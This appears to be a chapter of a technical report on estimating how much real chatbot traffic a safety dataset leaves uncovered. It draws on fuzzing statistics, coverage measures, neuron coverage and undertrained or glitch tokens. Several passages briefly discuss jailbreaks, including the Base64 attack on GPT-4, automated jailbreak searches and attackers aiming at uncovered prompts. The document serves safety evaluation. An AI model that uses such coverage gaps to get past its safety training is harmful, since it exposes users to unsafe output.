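The method also needs far fewer prompts to show that a gap is small. If all n independent prompts have a safety example, the uncovered mass is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a larger uncovered mass would have produced at least one prompt without a safety example more than 95% of the time. An upper limit of 0.001 takes about 3,000 prompts, whereas the guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz needed 26 million. Mossel and Ohannessian's impossibility result doesn't apply, since the uncovered mass stays fixed while the fresh sample grows. Measuring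 an uncovered mass of 0.001 to within a fifth of its value would take about 96,000 prompts, which is many more but still feasible.

The fresh prompts should come from different users where possible. Suppose the developer instead draws 100 conversations with ten prompts each, and the correlation between prompts in the same conversation is 0.5. The estimate is still right on average, but the margin of error grows from 2.4 percentage points to about 5.6.

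Few people have both the safety data and the usage logs needed to make this estimate. Outsiders can inspect the safety data for Tülu 3, but nobody has logs of all its use, because anyone can download the model and run it privately. Companies that run their own chatbots have the logs, but *WildTeaming at Scale* notes that frontier developers kept their safety training data private even when they released their models.

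A fresh sample also can't predict future traffic, so the developer has to repeat it, and small changes will be hard to detect. With 1,000 prompts a month, the margin of error on the difference between two months is about 3.4 percentage points, so a rise from 18% to 20% could easily be chance.

Classification errors can matter more than sampling error. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks 5% of covered prompts as uncovered and 10% of uncovered prompts as covered. An observed uncovered share of 18% then corresponds to a true share of about 15%, which is outside the reported interval. Errors in classifying the safety data can be worse, because one misclassified example makes an entire kind of prompt look covered. Requiring several examples before counting a kind as covered reduces that risk.

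Even people have trouble telling some harmful requests from harmless ones. Fluent speakers who checked MSafeTemp prompts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. If an estimate counts harmful and harmless requests as different kinds of input, the developer should have people check part of the sample and then correct the estimate for the labeling errors they find.

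A sample of n prompts also provides little information about kinds of input with a frequency below about 3/n. A thousand prompts will miss a kind of input with a probability of 0.0001 about 90% of the time. Even if all thousand prompts have a safety example, up to 0.3% of traffic could still be uncovered. On a service that receives ten million prompts a day, that is 30,000 prompts, and an attacker can choose to send only uncovered prompts.

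## What software testing found when it used the same estimators and coverage measures

A fuzzer tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. If a week of fuzzing causes no crash, either the program is sound or the fuzzer hasn't yet produced an input that crashes it. Software testers have used the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much risk remains. They can check that estimate far more easily than a chatbot's developer can, because a fuzzer can produce another hundred million inputs in about a day.

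### Program behaviours as species

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed treating each generated input as an individual animal and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. A behaviour could be the path an input takes through the code, the statements it executes, or the place where it crashes. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use, and defined a species as a path together with whether the program crashed. A second tool, AddressSanitizer, made the program crash whenever it detected a memory error, so that these errors would be noticeable.

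| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.0000070 | 0.00000076 |
| Inputs expected before the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

AFL's own display gave the opposite impression. It listed the most recent new path as 18 minutes old at 12 hours but only 31 seconds old at 24 hours, even though new paths had become about nine times rarer.

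The estimate can also be used to bound the chance of a crash, even though there weren't any. Each path can be split into two kinds, one for inputs that take it and crash and one for inputs that take it and don't. Because no input has crashed, every crashing kind is still unseen, so the chance that the next input crashes can't exceed the chance that it belongs to an unseen kind. The split doesn't change the number of singletons, because every input so far belongs to a non-crashing kind. So f1/n is also an estimated upper limit on the residual risk, which is testers' term for the chance that the next input exposes a bug. After 24 hours that limit was about eight in ten million.

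This argument requires the fuzzer to draw inputs from one fixed distribution, and the result covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate. Testing with only valid files gives no information about bugs that need an invalid one. The bug also has to be detectable, and AddressSanitizer won't flag a library that silently decodes a picture in the wrong colours. The same input must also always produce the same behaviour. For programs that behave randomly, Böhme suggests counting the random choices as part of the input, which would also work for a chatbot.

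A safety dataset doesn't meet these conditions, even if the developer drew it at random from the logs. A fuzzer runs the program on each input it generates and checks the outcome, whereas a safety example records the answer the developer wanted. The dataset's missing mass therefore doesn't limit how often the model can fail. The argument applies to a random sample of *test* prompts if the model answered all of them safely and the grader would have caught any unsafe answer.

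Even then, the 3/n rule from the previous section gives a tighter limit on the failure rate. For 124.8 million inputs without a crash, that limit is 0.000000024, about a thirtieth of the Good–Turing figure. It is also more trustworthy when there are no singletons. If every input takes the same path and one input in n causes a crash, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but a run of n inputs has about a 37% chance of containing no crash. For a fixed generator with reliable crash detection, the Good–Turing estimate is therefore mainly useful for showing how often new behaviour still appears.

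The estimator works well when its assumptions hold. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates the Enigma operators' uneven choice of keys. In 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, giving an estimated probability of 0.401 that the next message would use a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 412 used a key that hadn't appeared in the sample. The difference between 0.401 and 0.412 is well within chance variation.

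### Fuzzers that learn from their finds

Most modern fuzzers change the distribution they draw inputs from as they run. AFL, for example, saves any input that reaches new code and makes further inputs by changing it slightly, so each discovery makes related discoveries more likely. Testers call this greybox fuzzing, as opposed to blackbox fuzzing, which ignores such feedback. The feedback introduces an error into the estimates called adaptive bias.

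An invented example shows how large the underestimate can be. A fuzzer has generated a million inputs and found ten singletons, so the estimated chance of a discovery is 0.00001. The next input starts with the four bytes that mark a valid image file, and it reaches new code. The fuzzer saves that input and bases half of its later inputs on it, and one in twenty of those reaches something new. The chance of a discovery is now at least 0.025, but the estimate has risen only to 0.000011. It is too low by a factor of more than 2,000 because nearly all the inputs in its denominator date from before the discovery.

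Böhme recorded jumps like this. Ten minutes into one libjpeg-turbo campaign, the inputs had executed 70.5% of the statements. The extrapolated figure for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. In one of a separate set of ten campaigns on the same library, the number of paths seemed to have levelled off at about 2,000, then rose to about 2,500 after some 65 hours.

In the 2018 paper, Böhme nevertheless expected the bias to fade, because discoveries slow down as a campaign continues and the distribution should then settle. In tests on six programs, Good–Turing estimates from ten campaigns on the same program agreed to within an order of magnitude. That is reassuring about chance variation, but all ten campaigns used the same learning fuzzer and could share its bias.

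Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below the permitted risk may have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer. The 3/n rule doesn't solve this, because it also assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as earlier ones.

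*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes and retests two kinds of correction proposed in earlier work. The Reset estimator counts singletons only among inputs generated since a recent discovery. The Mean Local estimator keeps separate counts for each saved input and uses them to estimate the chance that altering that input will reveal something new. It then averages these chances, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input.

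Lee and Böhme ran AFL++, a successor to AFL, on eight programs for 24 hours, with 20 runs per program. Reset's estimates were too low by a factor of more than 100 on every program, and by a factor of about 2,600 on average on a logarithmic scale. This may be partly because the formula, as they give it, divides the number of recent singletons by the number of inputs since the start of the campaign. Mean Local's estimates were about 70 times too high on average. On the database program Sqlite3 its average error was 4.6, even though a probability can't exceed 1. One cause is that saved inputs the fuzzer hasn't yet altered get a high default value, and a learning fuzzer keeps adding such inputs.

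An estimate that is 70 times too high wastes computing time, while one that is 2,600 times too low can lead an engineer to release vulnerable software. Mean Local is therefore the safer choice, but neither estimator is accurate enough to certify that a risk is small.

Automated jailbreak searches can have the same problem, because many of them save prompts that nearly worked and rewrite them. A developer can avoid it by running the search, freezing it so that it stops learning, and then drawing a fresh batch of prompts from the frozen version. The usual intervals apply to that batch if the draws are independent. The result describes only the frozen search, though, and an attacker who keeps learning may do better.

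### Inputs that show several behaviours at once

Adaptive bias makes the estimate too low, but counting one input toward several kinds, which is also common in fuzzing, makes it too high. An input takes only one path but may execute thousands of statements. If the kinds are statements, f1/n estimates the average number of new statements per input, which can be far larger than the chance that the next input does something new.

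Lee and Böhme describe a program with a rarely used section about a thousand statements long. After 99 inputs, the program has executed four statements exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth input enters the rare section and raises that count to 1,021, and the estimate jumps to 10.21.

Their remedy comes from Ma and Chao's 1993 study of Chinese poems, where characters that tend to occur together caused a similar problem. It counts the inputs that contain at least one singleton, instead of counting the singletons. Three of the hundred inputs do, so the estimate is 0.03. This applies the leave-one-out argument correctly to inputs with several behaviours, because an input adds something new exactly when it contains a behaviour that none of the others has.

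They tested the change on the same eight programs with the fuzzer's learning switched off. It made a large difference in one run on the font library Freetype2. After 24 hours, 425 pieces of code had been executed exactly once, but by only 59 inputs. The fuzzer then generated as many inputs again, and 58 of them reached code that the first batch had missed. The usual count of 425 was more than seven times too high, while the corrected count of 59 was almost exactly right. The correction didn't help in a run on the image library Libpng, where both methods gave six and the true number was three.

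Across the eight programs, the corrected estimate's median error was about a fifth of the usual estimate's. This can greatly change when a tester stops. On Sqlite3, the chance of reaching new code fell below one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes on average. The corrected estimate fell below that threshold after 7.2 minutes, and the usual estimate after almost six hours. In the learning campaigns, the same correction improved Mean Local on every program, but the corrected version was still about 33 times too high on average.

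A developer who labels prompts by language, topic and format should make the same change. If a sample's only prompt in Hausa is also its only one in Base64 and its only one about veterinary medicine, counting labels gives three singletons, even though all three come from one prompt.

Lee and Böhme also compared both estimates with the actual chance of finding a bug, using four programs in which unguided fuzzing could find bugs within a day. Across the four programs, the corrected estimate's average error was 38 to 348 times the true risk, and the usual estimate's was 124 to 3,557 times. Most new behaviour is harmless, so even a good estimate of the chance of new behaviour is a very loose upper limit on the chance of a bug. A language model could have a similar gap between uncovered mass and unsafe answers, but we can't infer its size from the software figures.

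### How much code a fuzzer could reach

Testers also want to know what share of the reachable code they have covered. The total is hard to determine because some code can't run on any input, and no general method can identify all such code. So they estimate it with methods such as Chao1, which gives a lower bound on the number of kinds. In Böhme's week-long example, AFL had found 5,392 paths out of an estimated 5,408.

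Because the true value was unknown, Böhme used the estimate at 100 hours as the reference for estimates made earlier in the same campaign. The measured error therefore had to shrink towards zero as the campaign approached 100 hours, even if the reference was wrong. The reference was not stable for the program libxml2, where the average number of paths found rose from 7,656 at 100 hours to 10,846 at 800 hours. The average figures at six hours imply a total of about 8,850 paths, well below the 800-hour average.

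*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a better test for 12 estimators, including several descendants of Chao1. It is a registered report, which sets out the method before the experiment, so it contains no results. The group's publication page still lists it as a registered report.

The researchers plan to create 100 programs averaging 100,000 lines each. They randomly generate grammars, which are sets of rules for building valid text, and convert each into a parser, a program that checks text against the rules. Because they generate the programs, they know which parts an input can reach. They add unreachable parts so that an estimator that always outputs "100%" will fail. They plan to fuzz each program 100 times, for at least 24 hours each time, and check whether each estimator's 90% confidence interval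 contains the true total.

Liyanage and colleagues will also use 32 real programs, for which the true total of reachable code is unknown. Fuzzers generate inputs too quickly for researchers to record everything about each one, so earlier studies grouped inputs into 15-minute periods and recorded which code ran in each period. The total amount of reachable code shouldn't depend on whether the periods last 5, 15 or 60 minutes. If changing the length moves an estimate outside its margin of error, the estimate is unreliable. This check comes from a 2024 study by Kuznetsov and others, who found that such estimators failed it when applied to mutation testing, a technique that plants artificial faults in a program.

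A developer could run the same check on chat logs by recording which kinds of prompt appear each day, then each week, and estimating the total number of kinds from each record. If the two estimates differed greatly, the developer would have good reason to distrust both. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they were accurate, because users missing from the daily record would also be missing from the weekly one.

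Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* that existing estimators can be inaccurate and unstable, often overestimating the reachable code. They tried to improve on these estimators by fitting six standard formulas to the distribution of discoveries in seven programs. The Zipf–Mandelbrot formula, which describes a heavy tail, fitted best, but its estimates of reachable code were no more accurate than theirs.

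A developer who chooses between formulas by checking which fits their logs is relying on weak evidence, because a good fit to the kinds of prompt that appeared reveals little about much rarer kinds that didn't. For the running example of 10,000 prompts, two formulas based on a gamma distribution gave 2,700 and 4,050 unseen kinds.

Some testers hope that an estimate is reliable once the number of singletons has fallen to the number of kinds seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this. If all kinds are equally common, there are at that point no more unseen kinds than singletons. But a million extremely rare kinds could remain unseen without noticeably affecting either count. The researchers acknowledge that one can construct exceptions but expect them to be uncommon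 in real programs. The running example, with 1,200 singletons and 400 kinds seen twice, is far from meeting the condition.

Their plan also says that earlier evaluations found systematic underestimates, whereas the study with results mentions frequent overestimates. Both kinds of error occurred in Böhme's tests, where the estimated number of paths after one minute was about seven times the reference for one program and 90% below it for another.

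### Whether covering more code finds more faults

Testers used coverage measures long before they borrowed estimators from ecology. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. A branch is one possible outcome of a decision in the program, and branch coverage is the share of branches that at least one test takes. If a program waives a fee on orders over £100, that decision has two branches, and covering both requires testing an order above £100 and one of £100 or less.

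Full statement coverage doesn't guarantee that tests find every fault, because it ignores the values that reach each statement. For example, a function that divides distance by time to get an average speed crashes when the time is zero. A single test with a distance of 100 kilometres and a time of two hours executes the whole function but doesn't reveal the crash.

Larger test suites usually cover more code and find more faults, so a correlation between coverage and fault detection could just reflect suite size. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) controlled for size in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They assembled 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by picking at random from the developers' own tests. They made small artificial changes to each program and counted how many each suite detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation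 between coverage and detected changes was low to moderate. Stricter forms of coverage did not predict detection any better.

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020) objects to holding size fixed. Testers who aim for higher coverage normally add tests, so size is part of how coverage improves a suite. Random suites of equal size may not resemble any suite a tester would write. This is a fair objection to using the 2014 result as advice against pursuing coverage, but the result is still relevant to whether you learn much about a suite from its coverage score once you know its size.

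Comparisons of fuzzers also give mixed results, since the fuzzer that covers the most code isn't reliably the one that finds the most bugs. A low coverage score is therefore more informative than a high one, because a test suite can't reveal a fault in code it never runs.

Even this weaker conclusion doesn't fully carry over to safety training. A test can't find a crash in code it doesn't run, but a model can refuse a kind of request that its safety data never contained, so a gap in that data is only a reason to test the model on those requests.

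### Combinations of input features

Combination coverage is measured over features of the inputs instead of parts of the program. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed it after studying what triggers software failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that most failures depended on one or two conditions and very few on more than a handful. In one NASA database system, 67% of the failures depended on only one condition, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three.

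This lets testers try far fewer inputs. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 possible combinations. There are 120 ways to choose three settings and eight ways to set them, which gives 960 three-way combinations. Each test covers 120 of these, and 13 well-chosen tests cover all 960. If no fault needs more than three settings to trigger it, those tests trigger every fault that depends only on these settings.

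The same idea could make a coarse grouping of prompts more useful. The request clusters, countries and learning concepts in the Claude.ai data form about 3.5 million three-way combinations but only about 70,000 pairs. A developer could count a prompt as uncovered if at least one pair of its features never occurs in the safety data, then measure the share of uncovered prompts in a fresh sample of real prompts. This share would estimate the probability that a prompt in deployment is uncovered. Ordinary combination coverage doesn't estimate that probability because it gives rare and common combinations the same weight.

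*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus et al., 2021) presents a measure for predicting how well a model will perform in use. It counts the feature combinations that occur in the data the model will encounter there but are missing from its training data.

The evidence that small combinations are enough doesn't carry over to language models. NIST obtained it by examining failures in conventional software, and there seems to be no comparable survey for them. Some jailbreaks appear to need several features at once. In the 2023 experiments, the Base64 attack on GPT-4 worked much less often when it changed only the encoding. The wording of the request, its framing and the earlier messages could all matter, and testers can only combine features they have thought of.

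### Counting neurons instead of branches

Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network. The network's learned behavior is stored in numerical weights, and the program that applies them runs much the same code for every input, so a handful of inputs can execute nearly all of that code.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a replacement called neuron coverage. A neuron is a unit in the network that computes a number from its inputs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. DeepXplore searched for inputs that raised this share and also made several networks trained for the same task disagree. The researchers used these disagreements to find errors, so they didn't have to label every input by hand. Their method found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including image classifiers and networks that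 steered cars.

That success doesn't show that neuron coverage was responsible, since the search also aimed directly at disagreement. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a term rewarding more varied neuron activation to existing attack methods, then compared the resulting test suites. Test suites with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural inputs and produced outputs skewed towards particular classes. On this evidence, maximising neuron coverage can make a test suite worse.

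One later refinement of these measures divides each neuron's normal range of outputs into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. *FuzzInsight* (2026) compares this and other measures as guides for fuzzing neural networks. Fuzzing guided by measures based on individual neurons reached at most 75.83% of the sections. Fuzzing guided towards sparsely tested regions of the network's internal representation reached nearly 79.83%, although it wasn't aiming at the sections. The second approach therefore explores more widely, but these coverage scores don't show which approach finds more faults that users would care about.

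On language models, the evidence concerns a slightly different use, detecting jailbreaks. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) compared the neurons that ordinary prompts and jailbreaks activated. The patterns differed enough for a classifier to tell the two apart with about 94% accuracy on average. Such a classifier could work well for detecting familiar attacks. The result doesn't show that a set of test prompts with higher neuron coverage finds more jailbreaks, or that training on such a set makes a model safer.

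The *Qwen-Scope* experiment from the first section came closer to testing safety data. It measured coverage by counting extracted features, which are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. Higher coverage came with better overall accuracy but also slightly more compliance with harmful requests.

### Why a language model has no list of branches

A program's source code defines its branches, so two testers who use the same tool on the same program get the same list and can see which branches their tests missed. They may not know whether a missed branch is reachable, but they can try to work out an input that reaches it and write the test.

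Researchers have several candidates for an equivalent in a language model, but these give different results. Counting active neurons requires a threshold for activity, and lowering it raises coverage without any new test. Extracted features depend on the extraction tool and on how many features it is set to find. Topics and attack categories depend on who wrote the list. Some models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Listing the experts requires no such choices, but developers usually train these models to spread their work across the experts, so ordinary text soon uses them all.

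Missed items also mean different things in programs and neural networks. A branch that no test has executed is untested, but safety training can change the model's behaviour on inputs that activate a particular neuron even if no safety example activated it, because the network shares its weights across inputs. A harmful request may also activate only neurons that the safety examples activated, but in a combination that none of them produced. Counting combinations would bring back the denominator that the first section rejected as useless, since even 300 neurons that are either on or off have about 10^90 combinations.

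A developer can still evaluate coverage measures the way software testers do. Testers plant faults in a program and check whether test suites with higher coverage catch more of them. A developer could similarly train several copies of a model, leaving a different kind of safety example out of each, and check whether the coverage measure identifies the missing kind. The developer could then test whether each copy fails more often on the kind left out of its training. If a measure misses gaps the developer created deliberately, it is unlikely to find unknown ones.

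## Undertrained tokens: a gap in training that can be counted

A language model's vocabulary is one complete list that two testers would agree on. Every prompt reaches the model as a sequence of entries from that list, called tokens. Anyone with the training data can count how often each token occurred and how many never did. A token that occurred rarely or never is called an undertrained token, or a glitch token when it causes odd behaviour. These tokens show fairly directly what a gap in training does to a model, although the gap is mainly in pretraining.

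### How unused entries get into a vocabulary

Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

That sample is usually smaller than the model's training data and may come from elsewhere. A string that is common in the sample but rare in the training data gets a vocabulary entry that hardly ever appears in training. A single document can be enough to produce such entries. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of code models, published the text they used to build its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several of its long tokens to one document that repeats a run of filler text to illustrate the maximum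 length of Java variable names.

Usernames are another source of undertrained tokens. The string " davidjl" is a single token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the model repeated it as "jndl" or "JDL". *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) suggests that it comes from the Reddit user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts in a forum for counting.

Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because the procedure keeps the shorter units it merges. A vocabulary with an entry for "TheNitromeFan" also has one for "TheNitrome", which hardly ever appears on its own. Other entries have no use in normal text. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, and developers often reserve entries for later use.

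The best-known case is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made public in 2023. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. According to Finke (2025) in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Rumbelow found that the tokens closest to the average of all embeddings in GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, were the ones that caused strange behaviour. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked a later version of GPT-3 to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it answered "Distribute".

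### Finding them from the model's weights

Developers rarely publish how often each token occurred in training, so Land and Bartolo look for evidence of this in the model itself. They first set aside tokens that hold only part of a character and tokens that no text can produce. To find the second group, they convert each token to text and split that text into tokens again. If the original token doesn't come back, it is unreachable.

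They then rank the remaining tokens by how undertrained they appear. Most models have one embedding for reading a token and another for scoring it as the next word. For these models, the indicator is the length of the reading embedding. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every training step, this embedding changes only when the token appears in the input. If the token never appears, its embedding ends up close to zero or keeps the small values it started with.

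Other models use the same embedding for both purposes. Scoring affects every token at every step, because the model also has to learn to give low scores to tokens that are never the right answer. This moves all the unused embeddings in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take some tokens that they know to be unused and average their embeddings to get a reference u. For a token with embedding e, the indicator is

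distance = 1 − (e · u)/(|e| × |u|),

which is near zero if e points the same way as u.

Finally, they test the 2% of tokens ranked most likely to be undertrained, using repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to appear next. They confirm a token as undertrained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

Land and Bartolo used OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to check the method against real counts. The indicators correlated strongly with how often each token had occurred in training, over ten orders of magnitude. Running the repetition test on all 49,575 suitable tokens confirmed 191. Testing only the top-ranked 2%, or 993 tokens, confirmed 175, about 92% of those 191.

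The test confirms only the severe cases. Land and Bartolo note that it is strict and that some tokens pass it but still cause errors in use. Some special markers that should never occur in training evidently did, probably because web pages and code about language models mention them.

### One vocabulary, different training data

Models often reuse another model's vocabulary. Their token lists are then nearly identical, so differences in how many undertrained tokens they have must come from something else. The counts below are of confirmed undertrained tokens in some of the models Land and Bartolo tested.

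| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 0.03% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 0.35% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 800 | 0.31% |

(The paper's own text gives 175 for OLMo and its table of results 178.)

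GPT-NeoX and OLMo are the most informative pair to compare. GPT-NeoX was trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and its vocabulary was built from the same collection. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but was trained on other text, and it has about 18 times as many confirmed undertrained tokens. GPT-NeoX is the larger model, but size is unlikely to explain the difference, because Pythia is about as large as OLMo and has only 14.

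This is a measured example of the support mismatch described in the section on safety datasets. The vocabulary fitted the Pile very well, but no measurement on the Pile could have shown how badly some of the tokens would fit OLMo's data.

Land and Bartolo typically find that 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary is undertrained, with wide variation between models. They test only about 2% of the vocabulary, so their procedure can't find more than that. For Qwen1.5 32B, an older Chinese open model, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed, and many tokens just outside the top 2% would probably have failed as well.

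### Why newer figures are so much higher

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reports far larger shares. It tested ten models on every token in their vocabularies, using three tasks from earlier work by Li and colleagues: repeating the string, spelling it out, and counting its characters. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks on it. By this standard, glitch tokens make up 17.17% of the vocabulary of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% of that of the recent Qwen3.8-27B.

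| A token counts if the model fails | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| any of the three tasks | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

Adding spelling and counting roughly doubles the Llama figure, but this explains only a small part of the difference between the two studies. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama3 8B, a closely related model with a vocabulary of the same size, and repetition alone gives 21 times as many in the newer study.

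Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the two papers define a failure to repeat a token. Tang and colleagues require the model's answer to match the string exactly. Land and Bartolo confirm a token as undertrained only if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. If a model gives the right token a probability of 10% and a wrong one 60%, the token counts as a failure under the first test but not the second. Tang and colleagues also test tokens that Land and Bartolo leave out, such as those containing only part of a character. The 2% cut-off seems to matter less, because it missed little in OLMo.

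The newer study counts the tokens a model handles imperfectly, and rarity in training is only one reason for that, so it doesn't show that undertrained tokens have become 40 times more common. Llama-3.1-70B fails on 15,878 tokens, 6,148 fewer than the 8B version, which has the same vocabulary. The two versions probably had largely the same training data, so the smaller model's extra failures are more likely to reflect its limited ability than missing examples.

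Failing to count a token's characters is an especially doubtful sign of undertraining, because a model receives whole tokens and has to learn separately how many characters each contains. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so the failures depend on the token. But the characters in long strings of code or punctuation are harder to count than those in short words, however often the model has seen the strings.

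### Reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one informal report for each. Only the GPT-5 report is clearly about the model's vocabulary.

Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". GPT-5's weights are secret, but it shares a set of tokens with gpt-oss, which anyone can download. In gpt-oss, Finke found about 936 tokens with very short embeddings, which suggests that training never used them. That is about 0.5% of the 201,088-token vocabulary listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation. Nearly all of the 936 are reserved entries or bytes that normal text doesn't contain, so users would rarely send them.

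The more troublesome tokens in gpt-oss had unusually long embeddings and included Abkhaz words, as well as phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. Finke asked the GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings, four times each. The models recognised only some of the tokens, and did better on those that appeared more often in searches of the code-sharing site GitHub. This fits the idea that some of these strings appeared a few times in the training data and others never did. It also means that a search based on embedding length alone would miss them.

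The citation for GPT-6 is a user's bug report of an endless repetition loop. Models can get stuck in a loop for many reasons, so the symptom isn't evidence of an undertrained token. The source for Claude Opus 5, Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), describes a short prompt in ordinary English that announces more text and then stops. The model sometimes invents the missing text, as if it were completing the user's message. *What Claude Saw Below* describes the same effect. Every word in the prompt is common, but its unfinished form may be unusual, and counting tokens would not reveal that kind of gap.

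### Repairing the tokens

To prevent undertrained tokens, Land and Bartolo recommend building the vocabulary from text that represents the training data and checking for such tokens after a small trial run. For models already in use, several groups have tried to repair individual tokens. *GlitchProber* (2024) adjusts activity in the model's intermediate layers when a glitch token appears, and *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds small extra branches to selected layers.

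Tang and colleagues change how the model receives the text, without changing the model itself. One of their examples is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. When the name was a single token, a model described a game about building forts. With a space between "fort" and "awesome", the model described the icon library correctly. Their method replaces each glitch token with a sequence of better-trained tokens that spells exactly the same text.

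Deleting the glitch token from the vocabulary works less well because longer tokens may be built from it. Removing "rastructure", for example, also breaks up "Infrastructure", which the model had handled correctly. Substitution avoids this problem and repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 71% for GlitchCleaner and 25% for GlitchProber. Smaller pieces may make spelling and counting easier for any token, but substitution still repaired an average of 82% of the tokens that had failed the repetition task. Some glitch tokens, including 5% of those in Qwen3.8-27B, have no alternative spelling.

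The repair works because the model already understands the same text in another form. A developer can't assume such understanding for a kind of prompt that safety training didn't cover, since the training may have included no example of how to respond to it.

### A share of the vocabulary is not a probability

Undertrained tokens can make up a much smaller share of users' text than of the vocabulary. Suppose 500 of 50,000 tokens each occur once in every billion tokens that users send. These 500 are 1% of the vocabulary but account for only one in two million of the tokens sent. On a service that receives ten million prompts a day of 200 tokens each, they would appear about 1,000 times daily. That is often enough for someone to notice, but the probability that any one prompt contains one is only about 0.0001.

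Li and colleagues did measure probability in running text, using datasets that other researchers use to train chatbots. They counted the tokens that seven models had failed on in at least one of the three tasks. On average, these tokens made up 3.4% of Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, and about 2% of two collections of shared ChatGPT conversations.

These shares are too high for tokens that training had hardly ever used, because they include some very common strings. Llama 2 repeated the German word "wurden" as "werden", and Vicuna, a model based on Llama, spelled "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n". The 2% is therefore the share of text made up of tokens that a model mishandled in some test, and the share made up of tokens that training had neglected must be much smaller.

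The probability also depends on the deployment. People rarely type code identifiers or fragments of web addresses into a chatbot, but an agent that reads databases and source files may process them regularly. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 glitch tokens on each of five models in tasks of this sort, including copying text and completing identifiers in code. The unrepaired models failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens. Since they picked the tokens at random from the glitch list, this is a failure rate for inputs that contain such a token, not a measure of how often such inputs occur.

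### Missing from pretraining, or only from safety training

An English safety dataset may lack thousands of tokens that the model learned well in pretraining, such as those for common Spanish words. An undertrained token is missing from pretraining too, so the model has learned little about what it means. These gaps have different consequences because a model has to interpret a harmful request correctly to carry it out. This is probably why the 2023 Base64 attack worked better on GPT-4 than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

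Tokens that the model learned in pretraining but that are missing from the safety data are closer to the problem of input space that safety training never covered than undertrained tokens are. Land and Bartolo's indicators can't find them, because these tokens keep their well-trained embeddings from pretraining.

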